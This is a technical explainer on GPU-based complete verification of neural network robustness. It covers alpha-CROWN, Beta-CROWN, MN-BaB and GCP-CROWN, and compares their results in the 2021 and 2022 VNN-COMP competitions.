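Suppose z lies in [−2, 2] and a later layer computes z/2 − h, where h = ReLU(z). An upper bound on this expression needs a lower bound on h, so

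z/2 − h ≤ z/2 − αz = (1/2 − α)z ≤ 2·|1/2 − α|.

Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a bound of 1. With α = 1/2 the bound is 0, which is exact, because z/2 − h equals −|z|/2 and is never positive.

In a real network, the verifier has to choose thousands of slopes together. It does this with a method called alpha-CROWN, which starts from the usual rule, computes the bound and its gradient, moves every slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and repeats. If a step takes a slope below 0 or above 1, the verifier resets it to 0 or 1 respectively. Every slope in that range is valid, so the verifier can stop at any time and still have a sound bound. In the example, stopping at α = 0.4 would give a bound of 0.2.

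If the intervals [l, u] of all neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program (LP) with the triangle relaxation. Alpha-CROWN can do better than that LP because its slopes also affect the intervals. For example, if a neuron in the next layer has input w = h − z/2, then α = 0 or 1 gives w the interval [−1, 1], so the neuron looks unstable. With α = 1/2, the interval shrinks to [0, 1], and the neuron needs no relaxation.

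The difference matters, for example, when the verifier has to bound ReLU(w) − w, which is always 0. An LP that takes the interval [−1, 1] as given can only prove an upper bound of 1/2, while alpha-CROWN proves 0. The LP solver can't adjust the interval itself, because the problem would no longer be linear. It could solve a second LP with the better interval, which in a test by Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave a slightly tighter bound than alpha-CROWN. However, they estimate that solving an LP takes ten to a hundred times longer.

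### The missing split conditions

*Fast and Complete* combined these bounds with branch and bound. In each round, the verifier split up to 400 open cases and bounded the resulting cases together on a GPU. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three small CIFAR-10 networks named Base, Wide and Deep, with a limit of one hour per instance. On Deep, an LP-based verifier with a similar branching rule took 2,855 seconds on average and ran out of time on 54% of the instances. The new verifier took 82 seconds and failed on 1.6%. It also examined more cases, 1,439 on average instead of 365. On the hardest Base instances, it examined nearly 97,000 instead of 1,843, so much of the gain came from bounding each case quickly.

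These bounds still ignored the conditions that neuron splits add. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that branch and bound using these bounds could therefore remain undecided even after splitting every unstable neuron. They used an LP solver to rule out cases that contain no inputs, but called it only when the list of open cases reached 12,000.

### Beta: adding the split to the bound

Wang and colleagues found a way to include the split condition without an LP solver. For example, a verifier might need an upper bound on x₁ + x₂/2 in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, where both inputs are in [−1, 1]. Ignoring the condition gives a bound of 1.5, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which violates the condition.

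For any β ≥ 0, the term −β(x₁ + x₂) is zero or positive throughout the case. Adding it can therefore only raise the expression there, and the result is still an upper bound:

x₁ + x₂/2 ≤ (1 − β)x₁ + (1/2 − β)x₂ ≤ |1 − β| + |1/2 − β|.

Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of 1.5. Setting β = 0.5 gives 0.5, the exact maximum, which the expression reaches at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. A poor choice such as β = 2 gives 2.5, which is looser but still sound.

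β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a standard way to move a constraint into the expression being optimised. Here the condition changes only the coefficients, so the last step is still a simple maximisation over a box. In a deep network, backward substitution works as before, except that at each split neuron it adds that neuron's β to the coefficient of z or subtracts it. The verifier then tunes all the alphas and betas by gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intervals, the best values give exactly the same bound as an LP that includes the split conditions.

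The betas also expose empty cases. Suppose one neuron receives x₁ + x₂, another receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the verifier considers the case in which the first input is negative and the second is not. No input meets both conditions. With the same β for each, the added terms are

−β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = −β.

If a case is empty, raising β lowers the upper bound without limit, so the verifier can soon close the case. A few gradient steps may not detect every empty case, but missing one only creates more work. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, a more careful search for the β values is certain to find the exact bound, which makes the method complete. In practice, the verifier nearly always finishes or runs out of time before it gets that far.

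### Thousands of cases at once

All the cases share one network and differ only in which neurons have a fixed sign and in the associated intervals, alphas and betas. A GPU can therefore stack the coefficients for many cases and multiply them by the same weight matrices together. A conventional LP-based verifier solves a separate linear program for each case, and LP solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU.

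Wang and colleagues' verifier repeats the following steps.

1. It picks up to n open cases and chooses a neuron to split in each.
2. It creates the two new cases from each split and bounds all of them together, usually with 20 gradient steps.
3. It discards the cases it has proved. For the others, it runs the network on the input where the linear bound is worst, which may turn out to be a counterexample.
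4. It returns the remaining cases to the list.

On Base, Wide and Deep, n was 1,024, and on some other small networks it reached 4,096. Larger networks leave less room in GPU memory, so n was only 8 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

To save time, the verifier also computed every neuron's interval at the start and afterwards updated only those of split neurons. Recomputing all the intervals after each split would have given tighter bounds, but Wang and colleagues found that checking more cases with looser bounds worked better on most of their networks.

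### How much faster, and how many more proofs?

Wang and colleagues compared Beta-CROWN with other complete verifiers on 100 instances for each of the three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average time per instance, with the share of timeouts in brackets. The time limit was again one hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based branch and bound | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
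| ERAN, 2020 entry | 806 s (5%) | 632 s (9%) | 546 s (0%) |
| OVAL, 2020 entry | 662 s (16%) | 280 s (6%) | 95 s (1%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Beta-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The ERAN and OVAL figures come from the 2020 competition, where each team used its own computer, so the times are only roughly comparable. ERAN's 2020 entry was slow but solved most of the instances, and on Base it solved 11 more than OVAL.

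A better branching rule accounts for part of Beta-CROWN's lead. Beta-CROWN took 118 seconds on Base with this rule and 226 with the older one from *Fast and Complete*. The better rule came from the Oxford group behind OVAL, whose own verifier took 309 seconds with the same rule and different bounds. Optimising the alphas and betas together also helped. On Wide, the verifier took 149 seconds when it optimised only the alphas, 89 with only the betas and 78 with both.

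The GPU accounted for only part of Beta-CROWN's speed on these small networks. On a single CPU core, Beta-CROWN took 249 seconds on Base, about a tenth of the LP-based verifier's time. With the GPU, it examined 26 times as many cases and took half as long on average, but solved only one more instance in 100. On Deep, the GPU made it eight times faster.

Stopping branch and bound after a few minutes turns Beta-CROWN into an incomplete verifier, so it can be compared directly with ERAN's PRIMA. Wang and colleagues compared the two on nine of ETH's networks, with 1,000 images each. Beta-CROWN proved more images robust on eight networks and tied on the ninth, the ResNet. Its lead was largest on fully connected networks. On MNIST 5×100, Beta-CROWN proved 69.9% of the images robust and PRIMA 51.0%, and on 8×200 they proved 73.5% and 62.4%. Beta-CROWN was also faster on both, although the two teams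 used different computers.

On the fully connected networks, however, Beta-CROWN used one of ERAN's own techniques. It spent 80% of its time budget tightening the neurons' intervals with mixed-integer programs before starting branch and bound. It did not use these programs on the convolutional networks, where its lead over PRIMA was mostly small. On MNIST ConvBig, for example, Beta-CROWN scored 79.3% and PRIMA 77.5%. PRIMA had been slightly ahead on that network in ETH's own comparison, which used an earlier version of Beta-CROWN.

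Results on another MNIST network, a small, adversarially trained convolutional one, show how much each technique contributes. Wang and colleagues ran each method on the same 200 images. For the row with branch and bound but no betas, they switched off the betas in their own code.

| Method | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN with the usual slopes | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
| LP on CROWN's intervals | 3.5% | 22 s |
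| Optimised alphas | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| PRIMA | 44.5% | 136 s |
| Alphas with branch and bound | 66.0% | 49 s |
| Alphas and betas with branch and bound | 70.5% | 21 s |
| Upper limit | 76.5% | – |

Optimising the alphas verified four times as many images as the LP, in about an eighth of the time. PRIMA's joint constraints more than tripled that number, but branch and bound verified considerably more images without them. Adding the betas verified a few more and halved the time. The differences between methods are unusually large on this network. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the same experiment, every method verified between 41.5% and 46.0% of the images.

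### The 2021 result

VNN-COMP 2021 had 12 tools and eight scored benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 800. Bak and colleagues report these totals for the top four:

| Tool | Overall score |
|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 779.7 |
| VeriNet (Imperial College London) | 705.0 |
| ERAN | 643.4 |
| OVAL (Oxford) | 581.8 |

ERAN and OVAL shared third place because their order depended on details of the scoring. Alpha-beta-CROWN had the best score on six of the eight benchmarks. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021), given at the event, listed only five category wins. Imperial College London's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* lists VeriNet as the winner of the sixth benchmark, mnistfc, but the final report puts alpha-beta-CROWN first there too.

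The next table divides the gap between alpha-beta-CROWN and ERAN by benchmark. The columns of solved instances give proofs first, then counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Solved by ERAN | alpha-beta-CROWN's score | ERAN's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21 | 12 + 2 | 6 + 2 | 89.0 | 52.4 | 36.6 |
| eran | 60 + 1 | 46 + 1 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 29.9 |
| nn4sys | 70 + 5 | 67 + 4 | 100.0 | 80.2 | 19.8 |
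| cifar10_resnet | 58 + 0 | 43 + 0 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| mnistfc | 49 + 21 | 34 + 22 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| acasxu | 138 + 47 | 125 + 46 | 90.7 | 78.8 | 11.9 |
| marabou-cifar10 | 1 + 52 | 0 + 52 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| verivital | 53 + 7 | 51 + 7 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 1.6 |

The gaps add up to about 136 points. Almost all the answers ERAN missed were proofs. It produced 372 proofs to alpha-beta-CROWN's 441, and found 134 counterexamples to alpha-beta-CROWN's 135.

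A benchmark with fewer missing proofs can have a larger gap. On oval21, a benchmark of 30 hard instances on CIFAR-10 networks, the best tool earned only 164 points. Each missing proof therefore lowered ERAN's overall score by about six points, and six missing proofs produced the largest gap in the table. On cifar10_resnet, 15 missing proofs produced a gap about half as large.

On nn4sys, a benchmark about networks that look up positions in a database, alpha-beta-CROWN's lead over ERAN came mostly from speed. The 2021 rules gave two extra points to the fastest tool on each instance and one to the second fastest. Alpha-beta-CROWN was the fastest on 73 instances, earning it 146 extra points. Without speed bonuses, ERAN would have trailed by only about five points of overall score.

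The result on the eran benchmark is more surprising, because the ERAN team had proposed it. The benchmark had 72 instances for two fully connected MNIST networks, one with ReLU and the other with sigmoid activations, and a five-minute limit per instance. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 60 instances, VeriNet 48 and ERAN 46. The ReLU network had eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, like the MNIST 8×200 network on which PRIMA averaged 395 seconds per image. If the competition instances were similar, ERAN's most precise relaxations would often have exceeded the time limit.

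### Why ERAN fell behind

The ERAN team lists several handicaps: the fixed choice of relaxations for each benchmark, slow arithmetic, and the weak CPU of the competition's GPU machine, which mattered because ERAN needed both a strong CPU and a strong GPU. The team does not estimate how many proofs ERAN missed because of each one. It also does not list the lack of a fast branch and bound, which, judging by the scores, seems to have been the most important weakness.

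The strongest evidence comes from oval21, because verifiers needed either branching or a tighter relaxation to prove its instances. For each image, the Oxford team looked for the range of radii where an attack finds no counterexample but ordinary single-neuron relaxations can't prove robustness, and chose a radius two-thirds of the way up. OVAL and alpha-beta-CROWN, which both ran branch and bound on a GPU, proved 12 instances each. ERAN had joint constraints and partial mixed-integer encodings, but proved only six.

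VeriNet's results suggest that branch and bound mattered more than the GPU. VeriNet branched by splitting neurons and bounded the cases with an LP solver, and the organisers ran it on a CPU. It proved 11 instances on oval21, almost twice as many as ERAN, and scored higher than ERAN on six of the eight benchmarks. ERAN could also branch, but only inside Gurobi and on the neurons it encoded exactly.

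ERAN's fixed relaxations made this worse. Branch and bound adapts to the instance, because it finishes an easy one after the first bound and can keep splitting a hard one until time runs out. ERAN had no such way to use the remaining time. The cifar10_resnet results fit this explanation well. ERAN was the fastest tool, or tied for fastest, on 36 of the 43 instances it proved, while alpha-beta-CROWN was fastest on only 12 of its 58. On an unscored benchmark of other CIFAR-10 networks, ERAN was fastest on 132 of the 150 instances it solved, but alpha-beta-CROWN solved 40 more instances than ERAN did.

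These figures also make it less likely that slow arithmetic was the main cause, at least on convolutional and residual networks, because ERAN was fast on the instances it solved. Faster arithmetic might still have let the team choose tighter relaxations, so the slow arithmetic probably prevented some proofs.

The weak CPU is a more plausible explanation on acasxu and eran, which together account for 41.8 points of the gap. ERAN did not use the GPU on these two benchmarks, according to the VNN-COMP organisers' notes to the 2021 results, and it was rarely the fastest tool on them. But alpha-beta-CROWN's developers also complained about the GPU machine's CPU. They too used Gurobi on the eran benchmark, to tighten as many of the neurons' intervals as time allowed. Alpha-CROWN then handled the other intervals, and branch and bound with betas completed the proof. ERAN, however, depended on the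 solver for more of its work.

OVAL's 2021 entry also used Beta-CROWN's bounds, so comparing it with alpha-beta-CROWN helps show how much those bounds explain by themselves. For harder instances, OVAL could switch to a tighter relaxation. It beat alpha-beta-CROWN on acasxu and oval21 and came within three points on marabou-cifar10 and verivital, but finished 198 points behind overall. About 163 of those points came from two benchmarks, cifar10_resnet and eran. OVAL did not support residual networks and did not enter cifar10_resnet, and it did not support the sigmoid network in eran. Alpha-beta-CROWN could run on both because auto_LiRPA already had the necessary rules. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had also proposed cifar10_resnet, with the stated aim of encouraging support for more general architectures.

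Beta-CROWN still relaxes each unsplit neuron separately, so within each case its bounds have the same kind of slack PRIMA was designed to remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on splitting the problem into many cases to overcome it. On oval21 that was enough to match OVAL's 12 proofs, but more than half of the benchmark's 30 instances remained unsolved by either tool.

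## What did MN-BaB change, and why did it finish second in 2022?

MN-BaB, ETH's entry in 2022, combines joint bounds on several neurons, which ERAN already had, with fast branch and bound, which ERAN lacked. Beta-CROWN branched quickly but relaxed each unsplit neuron separately. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes how MN-BaB adds PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints to bound propagation on a GPU and uses them to decide which neuron to split. In the same year, the alpha-beta-CROWN team developed GCP-CROWN, which also adds constraints across neurons but takes them from a commercial MILP solver.

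### Multi-neuron constraints without an LP solver

ERAN passed PRIMA's constraints to an LP solver on the CPU, which took up much of its running time. MN-BaB instead gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, written γ, as Beta-CROWN does for split conditions.

In the earlier two-neuron example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and PRIMA's joint constraint is h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1. The right side minus the left side is therefore never negative. For any γ ≥ 0, adding γ times this difference to h₁ + h₂ can only raise it, so the result is still an upper bound:

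h₁ + h₂ ≤ (1 − γ)(h₁ + h₂) + γ(z₁ + z₂)/2 + γ.

If γ is at most 1, neither output has a negative weight, and MN-BaB can replace both with their upper lines, z/2 + 1. Substituting the inputs then gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 − γ ≤ 3 − γ.

Setting γ = 0 gives the old bound of 3, and γ = 1 gives 2, the exact maximum. The property to prove was h₁ + h₂ < 2.5, so any γ greater than 0.5 and at most 1 is enough. Branch and bound without the joint constraint needed three cases for the same proof. A poor choice such as γ = 3 gives a bound of 3 at best, which is loose but still sound.

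In a deep network, MN-BaB does three things at each ReLU layer during backward substitution:

1. It adds the multi-neuron constraints, weighted by γ.
2. It replaces each neuron's output with its upper or lower line, where the slope of the lower line is α.
3. It adds the split conditions, weighted by β.

All three steps run on the GPU. MN-BaB tunes α, β and γ together using gradients and can stop at any point and still give a sound bound. Like Beta-CROWN, it is complete on ReLU networks. It also accepts sigmoid and tanh networks but is incomplete on those.

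MN-BaB uses the same procedure to tighten the interval of each neuron's input. Separate parameters for each end of every interval would take too much memory, so all the neurons in a layer share one set for the upper ends of their intervals and another for the lower ends. A shared set can't fit each neuron as closely as its own set would.

After a split, MN-BaB recomputes the intervals in all later layers, whereas beta-CROWN updated only those of the split neurons. This takes more time per case but is meant to reduce the number of cases.

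### Choosing which neuron to split

Two common branching rules were BaBSR and FSB, the Oxford rule that had helped Beta-CROWN. Both estimate how much each split would tighten the bound as if the verifier relaxed every neuron separately. A multi-neuron constraint may already have removed some of the slack that a split would remove, which makes the estimate less reliable.

Ferrari and colleagues therefore developed a constraint-based rule called active constraint score branching (ACS). After the gradient steps, a constraint with γ = 0 has no effect on the bound, while one with a large γ may affect it strongly. For each neuron, MN-BaB multiplies the output's coefficient in each constraint by that constraint's γ, adds up the products and takes the absolute value. It does the same for the neuron's input, then adds the two results to get the score. In the example with γ = 1, each output has coefficient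 1 and each input has coefficient −1/2, so both neurons score 1.5. A neuron that appears in no active constraint scores zero. Computing the bound already produces the γ values, so the scores take almost no extra time.

A high score does not always make a split worthwhile, because some splits take much longer to process than others. If MN-BaB splits a neuron in layer k, it has to recompute the intervals in every later layer. Ferrari and colleagues estimate the number of operations as

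cost = the sum of 2·dᵢ·Cᵢ over all layers i after k,

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Cᵢ is the number of operations for one backward substitution from that layer to the inputs. The factor of 2 covers the upper and lower ends of the interval. Cost-adjusted branching (CAB) divides each neuron's score by this cost and splits the neuron with the highest result.

Suppose a network has four layers of equal size, and substitution from layer i takes i units of work per neuron. A split in the first layer requires new intervals in layers 2, 3 and 4, which takes work proportional to 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. A split in the third layer requires new intervals only in layer 4, which takes work proportional to 4. MN-BaB would choose a neuron in the first layer over one in the third only if its score were more than 2.25 times as high.

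Splits in later layers also need less memory, so the GPU can process more of them together. On one of ETH's residual networks, the batch size ranged from 4 for splits in the first layers to 100 in the last. Choosing good splits remains an active research problem. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says the branching rule determines how far such verifiers scale.

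### MN-BaB against ERAN and Beta-CROWN

Ferrari and colleagues compared the verifiers on the first 1,000 test images for five convolutional networks and the first 100 for three residual networks. The table gives the share of images proved robust, with the average time in brackets. The upper limit is the share of images on which attacks failed.

| Network | Neurons | Upper limit | ERAN | Beta-CROWN | MN-BaB |
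|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 73.2% | 73.2% (38 s) | 71.6% (46 s) | 70.3% (26 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 78.6% | 78.6% (6 s) | 77.7% (78 s) | 77.2% (46 s) |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 37.3% | 0.5% (142 s) | – | 17.6% (91 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 48.1% | 47.2% (54 s) | 46.3% (18 s) | 45.8% (18 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 55.0% | 48.2% (128 s) | 50.3% (55 s) | 51.5% (37 s) |
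| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | 10,340 | 75% | 45% (115 s) | 52% (263 s) | 55% (171 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-B | 10,340 | 71% | 66% (49 s) | 67% (106 s) | 67% (38 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 11,364 | 70% | 11% (363 s) | 18% (497 s) | 23% (371 s) |

ETH's older tool, ERAN, did best on MNIST ConvSmall, MNIST ConvBig and CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. Its partial MILP encodings still worked on these networks, and it verified every image that could be verified on the two MNIST ones. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that such networks are no longer useful for testing new verifiers and researchers should use more accurate networks with less regularisation.

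MN-BaB did better on the harder networks. On ConvSuper, every configuration of Beta-CROWN and OVAL that Ferrari and colleagues tried ran out of memory, while MN-BaB proved 176 images and ERAN proved five. With BaBSR in place of ACS, MN-BaB proved 192. On CIFAR-10 ConvBig, OVAL came closest to MN-BaB, with 50.6%.

MN-BaB's lead over Beta-CROWN on residual networks is small. It verified three more images on ResNet6-A and five more on ResNet8-A, and the two tools tied on ResNet6-B. The abstract reports gains of "up to 28%", which is the relative increase from 18 to 23 images out of 100. MN-BaB was faster on all three residual networks. For the four convolutional networks with a Beta-CROWN result, that result comes from Wang and colleagues' own experiments, so the times are only roughly comparable.

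### Which parts of MN-BaB helped?

Ferrari and colleagues also switched individual parts of MN-BaB on and off on two residual networks with the same architecture. ResNet6-A had weaker adversarial training than ResNet6-B, so it was more accurate but harder to verify. The table gives the number of images verified out of 100.

| Branching rule | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
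| None | no | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| None | yes | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| BaBSR | no | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| BaBSR with CAB | no | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| FSB | yes | 45 (240 s) | 64 (67 s) |
| BaBSR | yes | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| BaBSR with CAB | yes | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
| ACS | yes | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| ACS with CAB | yes | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

On ResNet6-A, the constraints let MN-BaB verify nine more images without branching and five more when it branched with BaBSR. Changing the branching rule from BaBSR to ACS added four more, and adjusting for computation added another four. Together, these two changes added slightly more images than the constraints did with BaBSR, but ACS can't work without the constraints because it gets its scores from them.

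The constraints reduced the number of cases needed to reach the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the average time with BaBSR fell by only 14%. Each case takes longer to bound with the constraints, and many instances reached the ten-minute limit with or without them, so timeouts dominate the average. On some harder properties, MN-BaB took up to 33 times as long without the constraints or ACS.

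Beta-CROWN verified 52 images on ResNet6-A without multi-neuron constraints, and only the full version of MN-BaB verified more. Without the constraints, MN-BaB verified at most 46, so its underlying branch and bound seems to have been weaker than Beta-CROWN's. Much of the gain from the constraints and ACS made up for that difference.

### GCP-CROWN: cutting planes from a MILP solver

In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that a MILP solver, even with little or no branching, could sometimes settle an instance on which fast verifiers timed out. The solver succeeded because it added *cutting planes*, linear inequalities that remove impossible points from the relaxation but keep every possible one.

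PRIMA's constraints are cutting planes too, but they contain only the inputs and outputs of neurons in one layer. A MILP solver's cutting planes can also contain the yes-or-no variable a of each unstable neuron. The relaxation allows a to take fractional values such as 0.75, and a cutting plane can exclude them.

A variation on the two-neuron example shows how this works. Let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.5,

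again with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each z ranges over [−3.5, 0.5]. Adding the two upper lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + 2)/4 ≤ 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, because both neurons could be active only if x₁ were at least 1.5.

The solver can derive this from the MILP constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). Together they imply 3.5a ≤ z + 3.5 for each neuron. Adding the inequalities for both neurons gives

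3.5(a₁ + a₂) ≤ 2x₁ + 4 ≤ 6,

so a₁ + a₂ is at most about 1.71. Since both variables must be 0 or 1, their sum is a whole number and can be at most 1. This new inequality, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, excludes a₁ = a₂ = 0.75, which the relaxation allowed. The encoding also contains h ≤ 0.5a for each neuron, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5, which is exact.

PRIMA could exclude the same combination because both neurons are in one layer. The solver's method also works when the variables come from different layers. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to use any such inequality. It gives each inequality a multiplier and tunes the multipliers by gradient together with the slopes of the lower lines. Without cutting planes, it is the same as Beta-CROWN.

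GCP-CROWN runs the solver on the CPU and bound propagation on the GPU at the same time. Zhang and colleagues used IBM's CPLEX as the solver because Gurobi can't export its cutting planes, and they switched off CPLEX's own branching. The GPU runs branch and bound without waiting for CPLEX and picks up any new cutting planes in each round. CPLEX derives them for the original problem, so they remain valid in every case that later splits create. GCP-CROWN also processes the easiest cases first, which leaves the harder ones until CPLEX has found stronger cutting planes.

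Zhang and colleagues examined these inequalities on oval21, a benchmark of hard CIFAR-10 instances. Its 30 instances require 270 comparisons with a rival class, and 39 of these were too hard for alpha-CROWN alone. CPLEX produced 65,647 cutting planes for those 39 comparisons, an average of 1,683 each. All of the cutting planes contained at least one yes-or-no variable, and 99.5% involved several layers, so PRIMA could have produced very few of them.

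The average lower bound on the margin rose by 0.51 from −2.54, so most comparisons still needed branching. Only four of the 39 did not. In a large search, however, a slightly better bound can close many cases early. The effect is clear on the three CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 competition:

| Network | Beta-CROWN: time | Beta-CROWN: cases | GCP-CROWN: time | GCP-CROWN: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
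| Base | 118 s | 208,018 | 4.1 s | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78 s | 116,913 | 3.0 s | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 41 | 3.9 s | 111 |

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 instances. Beta-CROWN had timed out on three in Base and two in Wide, and each timeout counted as 3,600 seconds in the average. The three timeouts in Base account for 108 seconds of Beta-CROWN's 118-second average there. Most of the improvement in the averages came from solving a few very hard instances.

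### How the two kinds of constraint compare

PRIMA derives its constraints from the shape of small groups of neurons, so its output depends on which groups it selects. CPLEX searches the encoding of the whole network, so it can find dependencies between layers. PRIMA also works on sigmoid and tanh neurons, whereas Zhang and colleagues developed GCP-CROWN only for ReLU networks.

In MN-BaB, multi-neuron constraints raised the average time on ResNet6-A without branching from 0.4 to 13 seconds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still reports a significant overhead from such constraints and proposes computing them only for selected neurons. CPLEX may take as long or longer, but GCP-CROWN does not wait for it. If CPLEX finds nothing useful, GCP-CROWN continues as Beta-CROWN would.

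Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on several small convolutional networks, with 200 images each. They ran MN-BaB themselves with a limit of 600 seconds, three times GCP-CROWN's limit. The results on four CIFAR-10 networks were:

| Network | Upper limit | MN-BaB | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 42.5% (68 s) | 44.0% (6 s) | 48.5% (10 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5% | 46.0% (38 s) | 46.0% (6 s) | 48.5% (6 s) |
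| CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 35.0% (140 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 47.5% (29 s) |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5% | 49.0% (71 s) | 50.5% (6 s) | 55.5% (12 s) |

GCP-CROWN came close to the upper limit on three of the four networks. MN-BaB did no better than Beta-CROWN on any of them, although it had matched or beaten Beta-CROWN on ETH's residual networks. The four networks' small size may partly explain this. They have only two convolutional layers, so a verifier can bound many cases quickly, while Ferrari and colleagues found that MN-BaB's constraints helped most on larger networks. Each team also knew its own tool better than its rival's, and poorly chosen settings can make a verifier miss many proofs.

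On the 2021 version of oval21, GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the 30 instances according to the table in its paper, or 22 according to the paper's text. MN-BaB proved 10 in the same test. Zhang and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11 each, but the final competition report lists 12 each for alpha-beta-CROWN and OVAL.

### The 2022 result

The competition let each team choose its own settings. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report the results for 11 tools. Müller was also one of MN-BaB's developers. There were 13 benchmark scores, for a maximum of 1,300 points, and the top four tools were:

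| Tool | Overall score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,274.9 | 723 | 227 |
| MN-BaB | 1,017.5 | 585 | 227 |
| VeriNet | 892.4 | 526 | 228 |
| nnenum | 534.0 | 319 | 196 |

MN-BaB was a clear improvement on ERAN. ERAN finished 62 points behind VeriNet in 2021, and MN-BaB finished 125 points ahead of VeriNet in 2022. On oval21, ERAN had proved about half as many instances as VeriNet, whereas MN-BaB proved 19 instances in the new sample to VeriNet's 17. The scores are not directly comparable because the benchmarks had changed and VeriNet had moved to a GPU, but MN-BaB's lead over VeriNet fits the view that ERAN's main weakness had been its lack of a fast branch and bound.

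MN-BaB found as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but 138 fewer proofs. The next table breaks down the 257-point gap by benchmark. The columns of solved instances again list proofs first, then counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Solved by MN-BaB | alpha-beta-CROWN's score | MN-BaB's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 14 + 1 | 5 + 1 | 100.0 | 39.2 | 60.8 |
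| Carvana UNet | 39 + 0 | 19 + 0 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR bias field | 69 + 1 | 36 + 1 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| NN4Sys | 152 + 0 | 106 + 0 | 100.0 | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| oval21 | 25 + 1 | 19 + 1 | 100.0 | 70.4 | 29.6 |
| Large ResNets | 69 + 0 | 60 + 3 | 100.0 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| MNIST FC | 66 + 18 | 53 + 18 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 16.5 |
| Reach Prob Density | 22 + 14 | 22 + 12 | 98.8 | 89.5 | 9.3 |
| SRI ResNet A | 20 + 12 | 18 + 12 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 |
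| RL Benchmarks | 193 + 103 | 193 + 103 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| SRI ResNet B | 28 + 11 | 27 + 11 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 11 + 21 | 11 + 21 | 91.9 | 94.8 | −2.9 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 15 + 45 | 16 + 44 | 84.2 | 98.3 | −14.1 |

The first four benchmarks account for more than three quarters of the gap. MN-BaB's largest lead was on a benchmark from Collins Aerospace about the remaining life of aircraft components. Almost all of that lead came from a 100-point penalty against alpha-beta-CROWN, which correctly reported a violation but did not save the counterexample.

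### What can explain the gap?

The two verifiers' methods differ most clearly on oval21. The alpha-beta-CROWN team lists CPLEX as a requirement only for this benchmark in the competition report, so GCP-CROWN's cutting planes can explain at most about 30 points of the 257-point gap. Alpha-beta-CROWN's six extra proofs were worth about 21 of those points, and the rest came from bonuses for fast answers. MN-BaB also did much better on oval21 than in Zhang and colleagues' test. The instances were different, but ETH's choice of settings probably helped too.

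On MNIST FC, a benchmark of small fully connected networks, alpha-beta-CROWN used Gurobi together with intervals from alpha-CROWN. MN-BaB could also use Gurobi, either to tighten some intervals or to solve a full MILP encoding, but it proved 13 fewer instances. Hardware may have contributed, because the ETH team chose a machine with only eight virtual processors, and both Gurobi and PRIMA ran on its CPU. VeriNet's team chose a similarly priced machine with 32 virtual processors and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 16.

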